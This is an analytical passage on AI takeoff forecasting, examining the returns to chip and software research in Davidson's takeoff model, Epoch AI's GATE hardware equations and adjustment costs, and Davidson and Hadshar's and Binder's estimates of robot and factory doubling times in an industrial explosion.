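The return to hardware research is not on the list, although changing it directly changes the speed of chip progress. A calculation without AI automation helps explain this omission. Suppose effective compute must rise 10,000-fold, and a tenfold rise comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the biggest training run, as Davidson assumes. The remaining thousandfold rise comes from better software, more chips and more FLOP per dollar, at his central growth rates and with the lag described above.

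| Parameter changed | Value | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (hardware return 5.2, software return 1.25) | | 7.5 years |
| Hardware return | 4.3 | 8.0 years |
| Hardware return | 7.1 | 6.6 years |
| Software return | 0.8 | 8.4 years |
| Software return | 5 | 3.8 years |

The hardware values are the lowest and highest of Davidson's historical estimates, and the software values are the limits he uses in his simulations. The software return matters more than the hardware return mainly because it is much less certain. Its highest value is six times its lowest, while the hardware estimates differ by a factor of 1.7. Software also has almost no lag to overcome, because spending on it was already growing at about 20% a year before wake-up, and better chips contribute only about a third of the total progress needed. A parameter that modellers know fairly well can rank low even if the result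 depends on it. The hardware return would rank higher if its plausible range included 2.6.

The parallelisation penalty ranks third partly because it applies to both hardware and software research. It has little effect on long-run forecasts, because a lower λ raises the estimate of r to match, but it lengthens the lag. At λ = 0.5, chip progress takes exactly twice as long to speed up, so the model would take 14.5 years to reach the point it reaches in 7.2 years at λ = 1. A low λ also reduces the benefit of the sudden influx of AI researchers that produces most of the final acceleration.

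The ranking is rough. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the online version of the simulation, calls its analysis of which parameters matter "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects that changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because its effect may depend on the values of the others. For example, the hardware return matters little if the takeoff is over in two years but a great deal if chips have fifteen years to respond to higher spending. The reviewer suggests averaging each parameter's effect over many settings of the others and measuring how pairs of parameters interact.

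### Objections to the hardware estimate

Chips may be close to the limits of current technology, which would make past returns a poor guide. Davidson replies that he did not study the engineering and relies on the overall relationship between research and results. A return of 5.2 already implies that each doubling is harder than the last. The model also lowers this return by a constant amount for each order of magnitude of progress, until it reaches zero at the physical limit. A new kind of hardware could also improve faster than the current one.

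That rule affects distant forecasts much more than near ones. When Davidson wrote, a dollar spent renting a leading Nvidia chip bought about 4 × 10^17 operations. If the limit is 10^25 operations per dollar, chips can improve by a little over seven orders of magnitude. Doubling cumulative research would then make computing 26 times cheaper, compared with 37 times if returns never fell. A tenfold increase would make it about 5,500 times cheaper instead of 160,000 times. Davidson reports that limits at or above 10^25 don't significantly change his results, which fits with his takeoffs ending early in the approach to the limit.

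A harder objection to answer is that AI would increase research far faster than anything in the data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can find separate useful tasks to do at the same time and then combine the results, because designing the same chip twice adds nothing. With λ = 0.7, a million times as much research would speed progress up 16,000 times, which no historical evidence supports. The Full Takeoff Model also limits how much hardware research can speed up. Unlimited AI researchers with no additional laboratories or equipment would raise the pace about 100-fold, though Davidson calls that figure a "wild guess".

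The penalty may also apply too broadly. A comment under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* points out that its name refers to parallel work, but the equations apply it to all research output before adding it to the total. If AI helps one engineer finish a design in half the time, no work is duplicated, but the model discounts the gain as if it came from hiring a second engineer. A single value of λ cannot describe both kinds of help, so if the model were right about adding researchers, it would be too pessimistic about making them faster.

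Researchers have not settled this since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research "off the balanced growth path", meaning when research is not growing steadily, as further work. Such an estimate would need data from a period when chip research suddenly sped up or slowed down, but Davidson's ratios average over decades in which it did neither.

The same reviewer also argues that growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and deploying it shrinks towards zero. Davidson does not expect long deployment delays in AI research or chip production, because neither deals directly with customers and both face less regulation than other industries. His model also includes a lag for upgrading or building factories. Still, doubling FLOP per dollar every 0.3 years means a new generation of chips about every four months,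 while building a factory takes at least two years. The forecast for the last year before full automation therefore holds only if better designs can be made on existing production lines, or if AI builds factories much faster than people have.

Another of the reviewer's criticisms implies that chips matter more than the model assumes. The model multiplies hardware by software, so doubling physical compute always doubles effective compute. The reviewer cites experiments by Droppo and Elibol (2021) in which each doubling of compute for a transformer, the design behind most current AI models, was worth 1.18 doublings for an LSTM, an older type of network. If later software improvements had the same effect, a given fall in chip prices would shorten takeoff more than the model predicts. But one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

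The reviewer also asks whether the model, if started in 2012, would have predicted the following ten years. That test would be only partly independent, because the parameters come from some of the same history. The choice of equation is also a judgement. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, economists' term for models like the Jones equation, because he thinks it is the best available. He says "best" means broadly consistent with the evidence and free of obvious flaws, which is a weaker standard than being well confirmed.

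### Software, chip technology and chip production loops

Later work has separated the feedback loops that the Full Takeoff Model combines. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms that AI runs on. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. Epoch AI's GATE also links FLOP per dollar to research, and Forethought has studied the software loop on its own.

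Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, covers what happens if AI fully automates AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the return to software research is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress keeps accelerating only if the return exceeds 1, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. They give about a 60% probability that progress accelerates in this way, at least at first.

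The chip technology loop follows the same arithmetic but has a much higher return. If AI did all the hardware research and people replaced old chips immediately, then with a return of r and no parallelisation penalty, each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 43% less time per doubling for chips, with a return of 5.2, compared with 11% less for software, with a return of 1.2. Chip progress would also keep accelerating for longer. Under Davidson's rule for falling returns, the chip return would stay above 1 until progress had covered 81% of the orders of magnitude between today's chips and the physical limit. A software return of 1.2 that fell by the same rule would drop below 1 after 17%.

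The loops also strengthen each other, because AI that runs on better chips can do more software research. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study such links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper. Halperin's slides present the model as a network in which software quality, hardware quality and economy-wide productivity each have their own values of λ and φ. An error in the assumed return to chip research therefore also affects the model's results for the other fields.

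A simplified version shows how much depends on it. Let AI do a fraction f of the research in both software and hardware, with the number of human researchers and the number of chips fixed, and suppose that AI and people substitute for each other well enough that a 1% rise in AI labour raises research by f%. AI labour grows at the combined rate of software and hardware progress. Growth then accelerates if

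f × (software return + hardware return) > 1

Davidson's central returns are 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, which sum to 6.45, so AI needs to do about 16% of the research for the combined loop to sustain itself. If chips could not improve, it would need to do 80%. Across his historical estimates of the hardware return, from 4.3 to 7.1, the threshold falls from 18% to 12%. If rising production caused half of past price falls, the hardware return is 2.6 and the threshold is 26%. The hardware return therefore has a large effect on whether the loop can sustain itself, though it has little effect on how long Davidson's takeoff lasts.

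The Full Takeoff Model itself is less explosive at these levels of automation because it assumes that AI labour is a poor substitute for the remaining human tasks. Automating half of research gives at most the eightfold boost described above, however many AI systems there are. After that, AI labour speeds up research further only by taking over more tasks. Once it has taken over all the cognitive ones, physical capital limits hardware research, because chip designers need test equipment and production lines to try out their ideas. Beyond the 100-fold ceiling, the chip technology loop can therefore go only as fast as the world builds machines and factories.

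## Chip costs in Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates chip spending within the model, whereas Davidson set in advance how fast it grows once investors notice AI. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the average household's welfare over time. Chips and software together determine effective compute. The planner can use this compute to train more capable AI, which automates a larger share of tasks, or to run AI as "digital workers" on tasks it can already do. The digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

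In GATE, research lowers the cost of computing by improving chips, following an equation from the same family as Davidson's. Buying chips quickly raises their price, whereas Davidson holds chip prices constant.

### The hardware equation

GATE applies the Jones law of motion to hardware efficiency, H, and adds a factor for physical limits:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × (share of the distance to the ceiling that remains)

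I is yearly spending on hardware research, in dollars. The last factor measures the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 when chips reach the ceiling. H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. This differs slightly from FLOP per dollar, because a chip that runs for three years performs 3H operations for each dollar of its price. The starting value comes from Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost about $40,000. That is 8 × 10^17 operations per year per dollar, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^18.

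The online documentation that Epoch AI maintained in December 2026 has the same equation, but one important default has changed since the release.

| Default | March 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| λ (effect of more research spending) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ (how much harder progress becomes) | 0.0769 | about 0.027, implied by the return |
| Long-run return, λ/φ | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Growth of H at the start | 27.5% a year | 27.5% a year |
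| H at the start, operations per year per dollar | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Ceiling on H | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Hardware research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $100 billion a year |

The growth rate matches a doubling time of 2.5 years, in line with Epoch AI's GPU trend, and θ is set to reproduce it. The spending figure, about $90 billion, is a rough guess. Epoch AI started with Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with the second-largest spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. An error in this figure would not change growth at the start, because θ would be adjusted to match, but it would change how much room spending has to grow.

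### Where λ and φ come from

Epoch AI sets λ to 0.14, the product of two numbers. The first is about 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues estimated as λ for the chess program Stockfish and Epoch AI uses as the effect of research labour on chips. The second is 0.35, because research labour grows less than proportionally with the budget. When the industry spends 10% more, it gets roughly 3.5% more research labour, and higher prices, such as higher salaries, absorb the rest.

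Both steps are weak. There is no particular reason to expect doubling the number of Stockfish tests to have the same effect as doubling the number of chip engineers. Epoch AI says it relies on the study only "weakly", and chose Stockfish because the data were by far the best available. It gives no source for 0.35, and its range for λ is correspondingly wide, from 0.0625 to 1. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, cited by Erdil and colleagues, does at least favour a value below 1, since it found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input.

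Epoch AI calculated φ from Davidson's return of 5.2. The return equals λ/φ, so φ equals λ divided by the return. The original defaults used the labour value of λ, 0.4, which gives φ = 0.4/5.2 = 0.0769. But the λ in the equation is the dollar value, 0.14. Each doubling of yearly research dollars therefore produced 0.14/0.0769 = 1.8 doublings of efficiency in the long run, instead of 5.2.

Davidson measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars rather than hours of labour, so his 5.2 already reflects whatever part of past budgets went into higher pay, and the original defaults deducted it a second time. The resulting return of 1.8 does not fit the history behind his estimate. At that return, the 5.4% growth in research spending he used would in the long run support only about 10% growth in efficiency, and sustaining 27.5% would take spending growth of about 15%. The current default of 5.2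 removes this mismatch. The original defaults had the same problem for software, where they turned an estimated return of 1.25 into 0.44.

The current version's values for λ (0.14) and the long-run return (5.2) are also in tension. Davidson's method gives the long-run return only if hardware progress had already settled onto its long-run path, which takes longer when λ is low. With λ at 0.14 and research growing 5.4% a year, closing half of any gap from that path would take about ninety years, and the GPU data cover sixteen. So if λ is 0.14, the data cannot establish that the return is 5.2, and if the return estimate is sound, λ is probably higher.

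### Ten times the research budget

If yearly research spending jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion and stays there, efficiency growth immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ, from 27.5% to 38% a year at the default λ. The table shows other values of λ. The last column gives the total improvement in chips over ten years, with the long-run return held at 5.2 and the ceiling included.

| λ | What it would mean | Growth just after the jump | Improvement in ten years |
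|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | GATE's default | 38% | 23-fold |
| 0.4 | Extra money buys research labour one for one | 69% | 90-fold |
| 0.7 | Davidson's parallelisation penalty, applied to dollars | 138% | 410-fold |
| 1 | Neither duplicated work nor rising pay | 275% | 1,400-fold |

Without the extra spending, chips would improve 8- to 11-fold, depending on the row. With the original φ, the improvement at λ = 0.14 would be 19-fold instead of 23-fold. Nearly tripling the long-run return raises ten-year progress by about a fifth, while nearly tripling λ quadruples it. The long-run return describes where efficiency ends up after many decades, but λ determines most of the response to a surge in spending over the decade or two that matters for AI takeoff. λ is also the less well-measured of the two.

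A low λ means that a surge in spending speeds up chip progress only a little, which is plausible while chip research depends on scarce human specialists but harder to defend once AI does much of the research. The 0.35 in the default represents prices rising as budgets grow, but a company that runs AI chip designers could expand its research staff by buying more computing power. Each dollar would also buy more AI labour every year as computing got cheaper. GATE tracks only how much the research costs, not who or what does it. Epoch AI defends this as a simplification and suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks, but λ stays constant during a run, so the model cannot start with a low value and raise it as AI takes over. Test equipment and production lines might stay scarce even then, which would be a reason to keep λ low.

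### The ceiling on chip efficiency

The ceiling is five orders of magnitude above today's chips. Halfway there, at 10^20.5, the ceiling factor is 0.5 and growth is half of what it would otherwise be. Chips at that point are about 316 times better than at the start and still 316 times worse than the limit. Rising difficulty, through φ, slows growth further. With research spending constant at its starting level, the model gives these growth rates:

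| H (operations per year per dollar) | Ceiling only | Ceiling and φ = 0.0769 | Ceiling and φ = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 10^19 | 22% | 18% | 21% |
| 10^20 | 17% | 12% | 15% |
| 10^20.5 | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| 10^21 | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| 10^22 | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Under the current defaults, the ceiling slows progress far more than φ does. Because λ is only 0.14, research spending would have to rise about 140-fold, to $14 trillion a year, to offset the halving at the midpoint.

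In an unsigned review that Epoch AI published, the reviewer asks how the conclusions would change if the exponential trends were logistic curves, which look exponential early on and then flatten. GATE's ceiling already slows the trend, but it does so much earlier than a logistic curve would. A logistic curve with the same ceiling would still be growing at 99.7% of its original rate at 10^20.5, and would slow to half its original rate only at 5 × 10^22, half the ceiling. GATE's assumption is therefore more pessimistic for most of the climb. It resembles Davidson's rule that returns fall by a constant amount with each order of magnitude.

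The height of the ceiling is also open to question, because Epoch AI calculates it for 4-bit numbers but uses a starting value for 16-bit numbers, which take more energy. It estimates that silicon chips could reach about 5 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, and assumes that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the current price it uses. A dollar of electricity would then pay for about 10^24 operations, or 10^23 a year over ten years. Epoch AI's own conversion gives a 16-bit limit of about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule. Using that limit would lower the ceiling to about 10^22, and growth would halve after a 100-fold improvement. Epoch AI's range for the ceiling, from 10^21 to 10^25, includes this value, and Epoch AI warns that other bottlenecks could limit progress before energy does.

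### Fast expansion makes chips dearer

GATE has no learning from output. Making a million chips does not make the next one cheaper, and only research spending raises H. What the model has instead is an adjustment cost, which works in the opposite direction, because it raises the price of computing power when the world adds to its stock quickly. Let x be the computing power added in a year, as a share of the existing stock. The cost per unit, relative to the base price, is

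[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

where a is a timescale, two years by default, and χ is an exponent, 4 by default. If the world adds half the existing stock in a year, a × x = 1 and the cost is (2^4 − 1)/4 = 3.75 times the base. If it adds as much as already exists, a × x = 2 and the cost is (3^4 − 1)/8 = 10 times the base. Epoch AI's range for the exponent is 3 to 5.

| Share of the stock added in a year | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 (default) | Exponent 5 |
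|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.75 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

A tenfold price rise cancels more than eight years of research progress at 27.5% a year. The rise lasts only as long as the rapid expansion does, because the formula depends only on the current pace of expansion, whereas Wright's law depends only on total output. The two could operate together, and over a long expansion the adjustment cost would raise the price while learning lowered it. If the world added as much computing power each year as it already had, and lost GATE's default of 30% of the stock to wear, the stock would grow a thousandfold in about ten years. The adjustment cost would hold the price at ten times the base throughout. If chip production also had a 20% learning rate, and cumulative output grew in step with the stock, learning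 would cut the cost by about 90% over that period, almost exactly cancelling the adjustment cost.

The two-year timescale comes from data on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, for which the average time from the start of construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years across regions. Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement, setting it above the 2 that economists commonly use for ordinary capital because the chip supply chain depends on specialised equipment and materials. The reviewer, who is not named, calls the adjustment-cost assumptions controversial and asks Epoch AI to explain why it chose these particular formulas, but adds that modelling has to start somewhere.

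Some consequences of the formula look unintended. It applies to all additions, including replacements for worn-out chips, so chips would cost 2.3 times the base price even if the stock stayed constant. The base price is what buyers were paying for an H100 while AI companies were expanding fast, so it probably already includes some scarcity premium, and the model adds another.

The formula also measures the computing stock in operations rather than chips. If next year's chips are twice as good and factories make the same number, GATE treats this as a faster expansion and adds adjustment costs, although no new factories are needed. This delays the benefit of better hardware. Even without adjustment costs, better chips raise computing power only as they replace old ones, while better software improves every chip at once. The unsigned review praises GATE for this distinction, which the reviewer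 had not seen in earlier work. At constant spending and 30% annual wear, half the benefit of a small improvement in chips reaches the stock after 2.3 years without adjustment costs and about four years with them. A model that bases its adjustment costs on factory construction should arguably apply them to the number of chips and not to improvements in chip design.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt credits GATE with a better account than earlier models of how money from automation pays for new chip factories. But he asks whether AI could substantially speed up the construction of those factories, or even bypass the existing supply chain with new manufacturing technology, and he thinks the model in effect ignores superhuman performance. GATE keeps the timescale in its cost formula fixed, however capable AI becomes. Halving that timescale to one year would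 cut the cost of adding the whole stock in a year from 10 times the base to 3.75 times, and halving it again would cut the cost to twice the base.

### Results under modest returns and with the add-ons

At launch, Epoch AI reported that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with "modest returns to hardware and software R&D". The *GATE* announcement doesn't give values for these returns, but the model's default settings help explain why the result is plausible. By default, automating every task takes a training run of about 10^36.5 effective operations, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more than the largest run at the start (5 × 10^25). Running models for longer can make up for as much as 2.5 of these, which leaves 8.3. With ten times today's research spending, better chips would contribute about 2.1 orders of magnitude over twenty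 years at the original return of 1.8, and 2.3 at the current return of 5.2. Software and larger purchases of chips have to supply the rest.

GATE is most aggressive in its spending on chips. With the original default settings, it immediately assigned about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Expensive chips are worth buying because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays workers. However, the steep adjustment costs limit how much computing power the money adds. If an industry that had only been replacing old chips suddenly received a hundred times its budget, it would add only about six times as much computing power a year.

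Epoch AI nonetheless lists the returns to hardware and software research among the four parameters that matter most, along with the compute needed for full automation and the range over which automation proceeds. This is easier to reconcile with the arithmetic above if most of the effect comes from low returns. With λ at 0.14 and a return of 5.2, growth falls by 6% with each tenfold improvement in chips, before accounting for the ceiling. At a return of 1.8 it falls by 16%, and at 0.5 by 48%. Raising the return above 5.2 can therefore add very little, but cutting it to 0.5 would stall progress. Plausible values for software are much closer to these low returns. In December 2026 the documentation still listed a sensitivity analysis as future work, so the ranking rests on Epoch AI's experience of running the model.

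Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a harsher scenario with three optional add-ons:

- An "R&D wedge" of 10 reduces the returns that the planner expects from research, to reflect the fact that companies capture only part of the benefits of their discoveries.
- Investors give even odds that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

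With all three add-ons active, world output grows 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, whereas in the default run growth may exceed 20% a year at only 30% automation. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation in the harsher scenario. The add-ons also lower the planner's investment. In the default run, the planner invests 24% of world output, or about $25 trillion, in AI in 2025. The wedge alone barely changes this share, but adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15%.

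The small effect of the wedge fits the low λ. Cutting research spending to a tenth would lower hardware growth only from 27.5% to about 20% a year, so a planner who undervalues research loses little, at least at first. None of the three add-ons changes the adjustment costs, the ceiling or λ. The harsher scenario therefore tests whether growth survives cautious investors and immobile workers, but provides little evidence on whether the chip assumptions are right.

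Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they are not sure why the model recommends so much more investment than companies make. The possible reasons they suggest include fear of future regulation, doubts about automating physical tasks and errors in the model. They conclude that people should take the possibility of explosive growth seriously without being confident in it. By contrast, when Greenblatt ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he couldn't tell which parameters accounted for the difference. The fixed timescale for building chips and the weak response to research spending are likely contributors, since both limit how much AI can speed up hardware progress.

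Epoch AI describes the outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own view of the future. It considers the qualitative patterns more reliable than the numbers. One problem is that the program searches for the planner's best path by trial and improvement and sometimes settles on a poor one. An older version of the documentation advises users to change the parameters slightly and see whether a surprising result survives. The current documentation adds that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation, and that it omits bottlenecks specific to physical tasks, such as the need for robots.

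## Forethought's industrial explosion estimate

Davidson's takeoff model covers the years before AI can do all cognitive work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast machines could multiply afterwards, once AI runs the factories. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

In Davidson and Hadshar's account, AI first directs human manual workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. They estimate that bringing average workers closer to the best would double output, running firms better would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Robots and other machines then replace the human workers and start building more of themselves. Eventually, very small machines assemble products at the atomic scale. Learning rates matter most once machines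 build machines. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of that stage by the robot doubling time. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### A first doubling in about a year

One of their estimates assumes that American manufacturing makes only factories and equipment. In 2022 its value added (sales minus the materials and services it bought) was $2.6 trillion and its physical capital was worth $5.4 trillion, so it would reproduce the value of that capital in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years. The note misprints both figures as billions and inverts its doubling-time formula, dividing value added by capital.

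That figure is a payback time. Capital would double sooner, in 1.4 years, if new machines started work as soon as they were finished, because it would then grow continuously at 48% a year. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar start from an estimate of two years. Complex factories take time to build, and the estimate leaves out human labour, which they put at roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect running factories day and night to more than offset the labour cost. They then divide by two to four because AI would manage production better than people do, which gives "roughly 1 year or less".

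The division by two to four is the weakest step. Damon Binder, a physicist and researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, examined the gap between average and leading factories in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management. Closing that gap speeds up growth by much less than a factor of two.

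Binder nevertheless gets a doubling time of about a year without any such gain. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and data on the capital each sector needs. The calculation therefore includes the mines, power stations and builders that supply manufacturers. Binder finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when robots and AI do all the work, then adds obstacles one at a time.

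| Assumptions, added in turn | Doubling time, plants staffed around the clock | Doubling time, plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Robots ($30,000 each) and computing cost money | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.0 years | 0.58 years |
| New equipment takes one month to start work, and buildings six | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
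| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The two estimates are not fully independent, since Binder helped suggest the manufacturing calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. But Binder's data are much more detailed, and in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026) he maintained his estimate of a doubling roughly every year. Part 3 of his series assumes that producers can also drop offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. Under these assumptions, the doubling time falls to four to eight months with existing technology.

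Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours and might be twice as productive per hour with AI directing it, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a production cost of $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months.

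They think five months is too fast, because today's $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory where workers build the robot. A company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, but a stock that doubles every year needs a second factory within a year, so each robot has to bear ten times as much factory cost. Let s be the share of the robot's cost that pays for factories and T the doubling time in years. The stock doubles when each robot has earned enough to build another:

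240,000 × T = 100,000 × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T]

T is 0.9 years if factory capital is a tenth of the cost, 1.3 years if it is three tenths, and 2.0 years if it is the whole cost. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, partly because building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. They then allow for AI replacing the human thinking that goes into making robots, which could halve the cost, and again get about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the manufacturing figures.

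The note is inconsistent about the first doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", while the appendix concludes that it is probably a few years. The appendix notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot if production sped up as much as it did in surges such as wartime mobilisation. That evidence comes from an industry drawing on a much larger economy, which the whole machine stock could not do.

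Both of Davidson and Hadshar's methods also assume that machines make only machines. In the comments under *The Industrial Explosion*, one of the two researchers acknowledged this and noted that people reinvest only about 20% of output today. At that rate, doublings would take five times as long. Binder finds only about a twofold slowdown from consumption because he assumes people would save much more when returns are so high.

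### The learning table

Davidson and Hadshar wanted an experience curve for robots because robots that take half as much work to make multiply twice as fast. They found no reliable data, so they borrowed figures from other sectors. They also list a figure for robots from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

| Sector | Doublings per halving of cost | What doubles |
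|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Cumulative output |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Cumulative output |
| Energy | 2–10 | Cumulative output |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Cumulative output |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | Cumulative output |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Research |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates between 50% and 13%. Three of the ranges extend to ten doublings, a learning rate of 7%, and they do not explain why they stop at five.

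The research rows come from Bloom and colleagues, and the other rows, except robots, come from Nagy and colleagues. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that the two sets measure different things. They describe the research input as cumulative spending, although Bloom and colleagues used yearly research. To combine the sets, they assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots doubles. They find this roughly reasonable because twice as many robots give twice as many opportunities to gather data and run experiments.

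In an automated economy, research might well double whenever the machine stock did, as it would if a fixed share of the machines did research. Historically, though, American research grew faster than output, so the same history gives three doublings of research per halving, but two doublings of output.

For chips the difference is much larger. Davidson and Hadshar call Moore's law an outlier, but only the research figure is extreme. Measured by output, transistors need 1.2 doublings per halving, in line with the other hardware industries. If robot research doubled with every doubling of robots, and robots improved as chips have, the first doubling would take a year and the second only 11 days. A modeller who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the same conversion for the whole economy, even though it gives a more ordinary number there.

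The conversion also leaves out past research. If research has long grown 4.5% a year, the accumulated total equals about 22 years of research at the current rate. If research then starts doubling every year along with the number of robots, the total takes four years to double, and by then there are 16 times as many robots. With λ = 1 and φ = 3, costs first halve after nearly seven doublings of robots, and each later halving takes about three. Wright's law has a similar delay for steel, cement and other products that industry has made in bulk for decades, because a few years of extra output add little to the accumulated total.

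This delay would be much shorter if AI had already multiplied research before robots took over physical work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Research would then no longer be short of thinkers, and the number of robots would determine how fast it grows only if it were still short of experiments.

### Adding up the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar do not calculate how long a whole industrial explosion would take, but their figures imply an answer. If every doubling of machines multiplies their cost by 2^(−b), it also multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(−b). When the first doubling takes T years, all the doublings together take

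T × (1 + 2^(−b) + 2^(−2b) + …) = T / (1 − 2^(−b))

The denominator is the learning rate, so the total is simply the first doubling time divided by the learning rate.

| Doublings per halving | Total time if the first doubling takes one year | Total time if it takes three years | Doublings until the next one takes a week (one-year start) | Growth in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years | 6 | 52-fold |
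| 3 | 4.8 years | 14.5 years | 17 | 140,000-fold |
| 5 | 7.7 years | 23 years | 29 | 380-million-fold |
| 10 | 14.9 years | 45 years | 57 | 10^17-fold |

The total time varies by a factor of nearly four across the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely. The disagreement in their note over whether the first doubling takes one year or a few matters about as much. The early doublings take most of the time. At three doublings per halving, the first five take 3.3 of the 4.8 years and increase the machine stock only 32-fold.

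Like the toy model with a 20% learning rate, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, but limits on materials and energy make this impossible. The learning curves behind the formula are also based on data from a limited number of doublings, and a comment under the note suggests that they flatten as a technology approaches its limits, until research produces a new approach. A third obstacle is that machines take time to build.

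Binder's Part 3 shows how build time limits growth. Suppose a machine starts work only after a delay of τ years. New machines come from the smaller stock that existed τ years earlier, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. When τ is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to a. When the two are comparable, cheaper machines help much less, because g rises only with the logarithm of a. A factory that takes six months to build has an average delay of about three months, since builders install some of the materials early and some late. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so three months is close to the best that people have done with a large plant.

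| Doubling time with no delay | With a one-month delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 week | 20 days | 38 days |
| 1 day | 9 days | 21 days |
| 1 hour | 4.5 days | 11 days |

A delay has little effect on the first doubling time but largely determines the later ones. With a fixed delay, growth keeps accelerating as machines get cheaper, but the stock of machines no longer becomes infinite in finite time. Experience would also shorten build times, though perhaps not without limit. Binder lists steps that AI cannot speed up indefinitely, such as concrete setting, furnace linings curing and chip factories learning to produce fewer defects.

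In the comments on the note, a critic pointed out that a mine takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible plan, and then more than four years of planning and construction. One of the two authors replied that slow construction need not limit the doubling time. If mines took three years to build and robots doubled every year, each three-year cycle would have to produce eight times as many mines. Binder's figures support the reply at that speed, because a two-year delay on every building lengthens his doubling time only from 0.88 to 1.4 years. The argument fails at weekly doubling, when a three-year cycle would need to multiply the number of mines by 2^156.

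### How fast before Earth is full

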